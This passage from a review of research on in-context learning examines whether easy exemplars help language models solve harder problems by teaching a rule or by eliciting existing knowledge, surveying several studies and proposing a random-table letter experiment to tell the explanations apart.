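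Self-written exemplars are reliable only if the model can solve them. For a problem at the edge of its ability, the correct exemplars a model writes will tend to be easier than the problem, which recreates the easy-to-hard condition. Yasunaga and colleagues warn that on complex tasks such as programming, models may rely too heavily on the details of the exemplars and fail to generalise. They got better results by first asking the model to write a short tutorial on the core concepts.

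The best-supported explanation for the GSM8K results is that models copy the length of the reasoning they see. Fu and colleagues found that complex exemplars led to solutions with more steps. A model that imitates three-line solutions has to solve a hard problem in a few lines, and may skip a step it needs. This would explain why 24 short exemplars didn't match eight long ones, even though both prompts showed 72 steps. It also fits Malik's observation that reasoning was terse after easy exemplars. Hard exemplars had no clear advantage on multiple-choice exam questions, where the exemplars contained no reasoning to imitate. In Blocksworld, where the exemplars were plans without reasoning, easy ones did better.

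Solution length matters less once a model already writes long solutions. Fu and colleagues had models solve each problem 50 times and took the most common answer among the solutions with the most steps. On a trial set of 200 GSM8K problems, this raised accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent, but on the full test the gain was 1.1 points for GPT-3 and 0.3 for Codex.

Fu and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" in all their prompts, but this general instruction to reason did not remove the advantage of complex exemplars. Reasoning models are a better test of whether copying length is the main cause, because they write long solutions whatever the exemplars look like. If it is, hard exemplars should help them less. Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, a reasoning model, did worst with hard exemplars on the clinical notes, which fits this prediction, though it is one model on one task.

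## Whether easy examples teach a method or call up an existing one

When easy examples raise accuracy on hard problems, either the model has learned something from them or they have led it to use something it already knew. Researchers call the second case elicitation, and Hase and colleagues use it to explain their results on exam questions. They think a few easy questions draw out the model's knowledge of a subject regardless of difficulty. They suggest that the model may represent internally whether a statement is true, and that examples of any difficulty could prompt it to answer from that representation, but they did not test this idea.

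### The elicitation argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Easy exemplars don't contain the extra things that hard problems require.
2. They nevertheless help on hard problems almost as much as hard exemplars do.
3. So the extra ability was already in the model.

The conclusion nearly follows from the first premise alone, since anything in the answer that isn't in the prompt must come from training or a lucky guess. The second premise extends the argument to hard exemplars. A college-level exemplar contains some college physics, but if it helps no more than a high-school one, the model probably isn't learning physics from it either.

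Both premises are plausible for multiple-choice exam questions, but they fail on other tasks. In the last-letter task and in long addition, a few short exemplars can show every kind of step the longer problems need, so a model could learn the rule from the prompt. The claim that easy exemplars help as much as hard ones is weakest for GSM8K, where hard exemplars led to better results on hard problems, perhaps only because they encouraged longer solutions.

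Even where both premises hold, the model may already have had the answer to the test question. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that prompts with exemplars usually brought out more memorised training data than zero-shot prompts did. Most of this increase came from the exemplars' questions, even without their answers. When exemplars beat zero-shot prompting, accuracy correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text the prompts brought out. The correlation doesn't prove that memorised answers caused the gains, but it means that a gain from easy exemplars can come from eliciting what the model already had, without generalisation.

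### Learning a rule from the prompt

The best evidence that models learn from examples comes from changing what the examples teach. Zhou, Nova and colleagues put wrong digits into their addition examples, which ruined the model's accuracy. The wrong digits would hardly have done so if the model had needed only a reminder to add carefully.

Another approach is to use inputs that mean nothing outside the prompt. De Wynter (2025) did this on a large scale in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* and concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. The paper uses a definition from learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if its error on new examples is very likely to stay below some bound, whatever distribution the examples come from. In-context learning has the right form to meet this definition, so experiments can test whether it does.

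De Wynter gave four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, nine tasks such as parity, checking whether one string is the reverse of another, and following paths through mazes. The inputs were strings of arbitrary symbols wherever possible, and the prompts had up to 100 examples. Eight of the tasks had yes/no answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Because five per cent of the test labels were deliberately wrong, a model with the correct rule would score 95 per cent.

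Average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 exemplars. In one maze task, when prompts had exemplars but no instructions, accuracy rose from 9 per cent with two exemplars to 77 per cent with 100. The first figure is below chance because answers in the wrong form counted as errors, so some of the improvement came from learning how to answer, but 77 per cent is still well above chance. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly matched that of normal prompts as the number of exemplars grew. With enough exemplars, the models could evidently work out the task without being told what it was.

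Calling up a method the model already knows should take fewer exemplars than teaching it a new one, so the number needed may indicate which is happening. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten exemplars because they saw diminishing returns beyond that, which fits elicitation. The continued improvement on symbol strings as exemplars are added looks more like learning. However, the tasks and models differ too much for this comparison to be more than suggestive.

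"Not robust" refers to the drop in accuracy when the test inputs came from a different distribution from the exemplars. De Wynter made five test sets, one matching the exemplars and four increasingly unlike them, and summarised the drop as a slope. If the slopes are in percentage points per test set, which fits the spread of the scores, accuracy fell from the closest set to the furthest by less than 2 points with plain exemplars and by 5 or 6 with chain-of-thought prompts; for GPT-4o with chain of thought, it fell by about 11. These figures are averages over prompts with few and many exemplars, and the results differed greatly between tasks. Still, de Wynter's word "brittle" seems strong for most of these declines. The steeper fall with chain of thought matters more here, because most successes at extrapolating to longer problems used exemplars with written steps.

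### What training makes available

Nobody outside the developer can be sure what data a commercial language model was trained on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) by training small networks from scratch. Each prompt was a series of points on a curve, and the network had to predict the height of the curve at the next point.

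They distinguish three kinds of generalisation. In the curve-fitting experiments, these are:

| Kind | What training covers | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-task | Some multiples of sin(*x*) | Other multiples of sin(*x*) |
| Intra-problem | Simple curves and some combinations of them | Other combinations |
| Inter-problem | Simple curves only | Combinations |

One network trained on five simple curves, multiples of sin(*x*), cos(*x*), sin(2*x*), cos(2*x*) and sin(3*x*). Another trained on the first four and on combinations of sin(*x*) and sin(2*x*). Both then had to predict curves that combined all four of the shared functions, which neither had met in training. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better:

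| Test curve | Position in the prompt | Trained on simple curves only | Trained with one combination | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple curves | Points 31–40 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| All four combined | Points 1–10 | 0.218 | 0.031 | 0.359 |
| All four combined | Points 31–40 | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

With 30 more points, the network trained only on simple curves barely improved, while the other network's error fell by more than 97 per cent. That second network had been trained on one kind of combination and could learn another from the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning succeeds within a task or problem covered in training but fails on a new problem. They report the same pattern after fine-tuning LLaMA-3, so the model's extensive earlier training on text did not remove the limit.

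This failure is more serious than a difficulty gap, because the points in the prompt came from the combined curve itself. The network had exemplars as hard as the test and still couldn't use them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, reach a similar conclusion with a GPT-2 model given unfamiliar functions. The model behaved as if it were taking a kind of function from its training and adjusting it to fit the exemplars as well as possible.

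More varied training can extend the limit. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained networks on linear functions. Networks trained with little variety could learn only similar functions from a prompt, but beyond a certain amount of variety, they found a solution that worked across the entire range of tasks. This is compatible with the failure on combined curves, because a new linear function still belongs to the family the network trained on.

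These experiments suggest that examples can teach something new while also drawing on what a model already learned in training. The second network learned the particular curve from the prompt, since its training could not have indicated which curve it would see. But it could do so only because it had learned in training that curves can be combined. Similarly, a language model that extends the last-letter rule may get the rule from the exemplars and the tendency to repeat a rule from its training. It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models, because fitting a curve involves no written reasoning.

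### Copying surface patterns

A model can also learn something other than the intended rule from the exemplars. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying a nearby exemplar gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule and were also more accurate. Copying therefore explains the behavior of some models, but not in-context learning in general.

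In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested models on pattern tasks that require no knowledge from training and found that the models do more than recall memorised text. But the researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't an independent symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well regardless of which symbols were used or how the task was arranged.

The clearest demonstration of surface matching comes from an experiment on film reviews in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. The models had to label sentences as positive or negative after seeing 32 exemplars. The researchers edited sentences to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film, and corrected the labels to match. They then tested the models on edited sentences, using either ordinary or edited exemplars:

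| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary exemplars | Edited exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

This is close to an easy-to-hard experiment, since without exemplars most models did worse on the edited sentences than on ordinary ones. Easy exemplars greatly lowered the scores of three of the models in the table. A likely reason is that praise words perfectly predict the label in ordinary sentences, so the exemplars didn't show that "can't" matters. Qwen2.5-32B scored well below chance, as it would if it often relied on the praise and ignored the negation. Its Supervision Gap Recovered is about −208 per cent.

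This is hard to explain as pure elicitation, because the models could already understand most of the edited sentences and the examples made them worse at it. They also didn't learn the correct rule, which is the same for both kinds of sentence. The percentages imply only about 110 test sentences, but the drops are far too large to be chance. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B didn't have this trouble, so the weakness isn't universal.

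Irrelevant exemplars lowered the score only slightly. On ordinary sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.9 per cent with ordinary exemplars, 95.1 with exemplars that contained neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" instead of reviews, and 66.0 with edited exemplars. The model was evidently responding to a pattern in the edited exemplars, and wasn't just confused about the task.

Simple methods can also do well on some of the symbol-string tasks. De Wynter compared the language models with conventional machine-learning methods trained on 2,000 examples. On string reversal, a method that labels an input according to the most similar training examples scored 72 per cent, while the language models' best average was 61 per cent. An accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent on such a task is thus weak evidence that a model has found the rule rather than a surface pattern.

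### Showing only the answer format

The simplest explanation is that exemplars only show the model what format to answer in. Hase and colleagues tested this with their control prompt of trivially simple questions. ChatGPT wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in the layout of MMLU, such as what people use to wash dishes (a broom, a shovel, soap or a hammer), and 40 yes/no questions in the layout of StrategyQA, such as whether you can use a broom to sweep the floor. Each prompt used ten of the multiple-choice questions or eight of the yes/no questions as exemplars, without reasoning, and each score is an average over five prompts.

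Across two models and two datasets, the best prompt was significantly better than the others with the same format in three of the four comparisons, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the format alone isn't enough.

The control leaves other explanations open, because a question about dishwashing differs from a high-school physics question in subject and style as well as in difficulty. Real exemplars may help by showing that the questions are about science, which conveys more than format but much less than a method. On StrategyQA, hard exemplars without reasoning didn't help Llama-2-70b. Hase and colleagues take this as further evidence that the right format doesn't guarantee an improvement. It also means that hard exemplars can't serve as an upper bound in that setting.

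Another result from the same experiments suggests that much of the gain on StrategyQA doesn't depend on exemplars that show a method. Across questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b scored 62.4 per cent zero-shot, 70.0 with eight exemplars that gave only "yes" or "no", and 72.9 when the exemplars included reasoning. The answer-only exemplars were therefore enough to produce nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

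### Distracting facts in the exemplars

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* also tests whether the details of an exemplar matter in logical reasoning. In the task, ProverQA, the model must use given facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The researchers added distracting facts to the exemplars and shuffled the order of the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. For example, if an exemplar stated that Alice is a famous musician, they might add that Bob is one too.

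On easy problems this made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed above the zero-shot score. The hard problems gave a less uniform result:

| Model | Zero-shot | Eight intact exemplars | Eight altered exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
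| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The two large models from the older Llama and Qwen families kept about 70 to 75 per cent of their gain. Llama-3.1-8B lost all of its gain, and two of the newer models did slightly worse with either kind of example than with none.

The small changes don't show that models ignore the content of exemplars, because the alterations were too mild. About 94 per cent of the distinct words in an exemplar's facts appeared in both versions, and the solution was identical, so a model could still have learned a way of reasoning from the solutions. The wrong digits in the addition exemplars were a better test because they changed the steps in the solutions.

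The exemplars mattered more in a similar test on math word problems, where the added facts were irrelevant numbers. Llama-2-7B's score on the complex problems fell from 50.5 to 28.2 per cent when all 16 exemplars contained irrelevant numbers. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions didn't get worse. Smaller models seem worse at picking out the relevant parts of an exemplar, which would also make them more likely to copy its surface features.

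### Exemplars in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out steps even when the prompt doesn't show any, so exemplars with written steps lose one of their main benefits. Exemplars can still specify the user's intended task, the form of the answer, or an unfamiliar rule.

Exemplars may therefore add little on familiar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the large Blocksworld problems without an exemplar from Blocksworld. On hard ProverQA problems, eight intact exemplars raised the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by about 16 points each. They raised the newer Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 5 points and slightly lowered Gemma-4-31B's. The Qwen3.5 models ran with long reasoning switched off, so it can't explain the smaller gain. These models probably learned more in training about how to handle such problems.

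Exemplars can also do harm, for example by favouring a pattern that doesn't hold for the test problem, as in the film-review results. A model that reasons at length might detect the mismatch, but it might also use its reasoning to justify the pattern.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at inferring a rule from exemplars. *The Curse of CoT* tested 16 models on nine datasets that require finding a pattern in the exemplars. Chain-of-thought prompting and its variants consistently did worse than answering directly. Writing out steps helps when the steps are known, but these tasks required the model to discover them. The paper compared ways of prompting, so its result may not apply to models trained extensively on reasoning. De Wynter left reasoning models out because their reasoning can't be controlled, but expects them to do better on symbol strings while remaining brittle.

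If a model does as well without exemplars as with them, its score on hard problems still reflects its ability, but an easy-to-hard experiment no longer measures what the exemplars add. Supervision Gap Recovered can then be badly misleading. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3 per cent zero-shot on the hard logic problems and 85.9 with intact exemplars. Suppose the intact exemplars count as hard ones, and that easy exemplars would have given 86.6. Supervision Gap Recovered would then be −0.7 divided by −1.4, or 50 per cent, which would look like a moderate success even though the model scored lower with either set of exemplars than with none.

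### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

To separate learning from elicitation, an experiment needs a task whose rule the model can't already know, and a way to make problems harder without changing the rule. One possibility is to combine three letters according to a table drawn at random for each test:

| Current letter | Next is k | Next is m | Next is t |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | m | t | t |
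| m | k | k | m |
| t | t | m | k |

To solve "k m t k", the model starts with k and reads m, which gives t. Then t followed by t gives k, and k followed by k gives m, so the answer is m. Longer strings need more steps but no new entries from the table. Each letter appears once in every column, so changing the first letter of a string always changes the answer, and a model can't succeed by looking only at the end. Counting the letters doesn't work either, because their order matters.

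The test would use twelve-letter strings under several prompts:

| Prompt | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Instructions without the table or exemplars | Guessing, which should give about 33% |
| The table written out, without exemplars | Whether the model can apply a known rule at this length |
| Three-letter exemplars with working | Whether it can infer the rule from easy problems and extend it |
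| Twelve-letter exemplars with working | What it gains from seeing the full length |

Five three-letter exemplars can show all nine entries in the table, and so can a single twelve-letter exemplar, in 11 steps. The experimenter can therefore compare short and long exemplars that demonstrate about the same number of steps. Three-letter test strings are also needed to check that the model has inferred the rule at all.

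If the model scored as well with three-letter exemplars as with the written table, it would have learned the rule from easy problems, since it could not have learned a randomly drawn table in training. If it did well on short strings but scored at chance on long ones, even though it could apply the written table to long strings, it would more likely be copying or using some rule tied to short strings. If it failed on long strings even with the table written out, the failure would come from trouble carrying out the steps rather than from the exemplars.

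Even a perfect score would partly reflect abilities the model already had. It surely learned in training how to look up entries in a table and carry the result forward. The experiment can show that a model learned a new rule from the examples, but not that it learned from them how to follow rules. To show that, the researcher would also have to control the training data, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did with their curves.

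Among studies that use existing language models, De Wynter's comes closest. It uses meaningless symbols, varies the distance between exemplars and test problems, and includes prompts with no exemplars. But the tasks behind the symbols, such as parity, are standard in computer science, so a model may recognise a method it already knows. The distance measures how much the probabilities that generate the inputs have changed, which can include a change in size, such as larger mazes, but it doesn't measure difficulty. The exemplars always come from the original distribution, so the study has no equivalent of the hard-exemplar condition.
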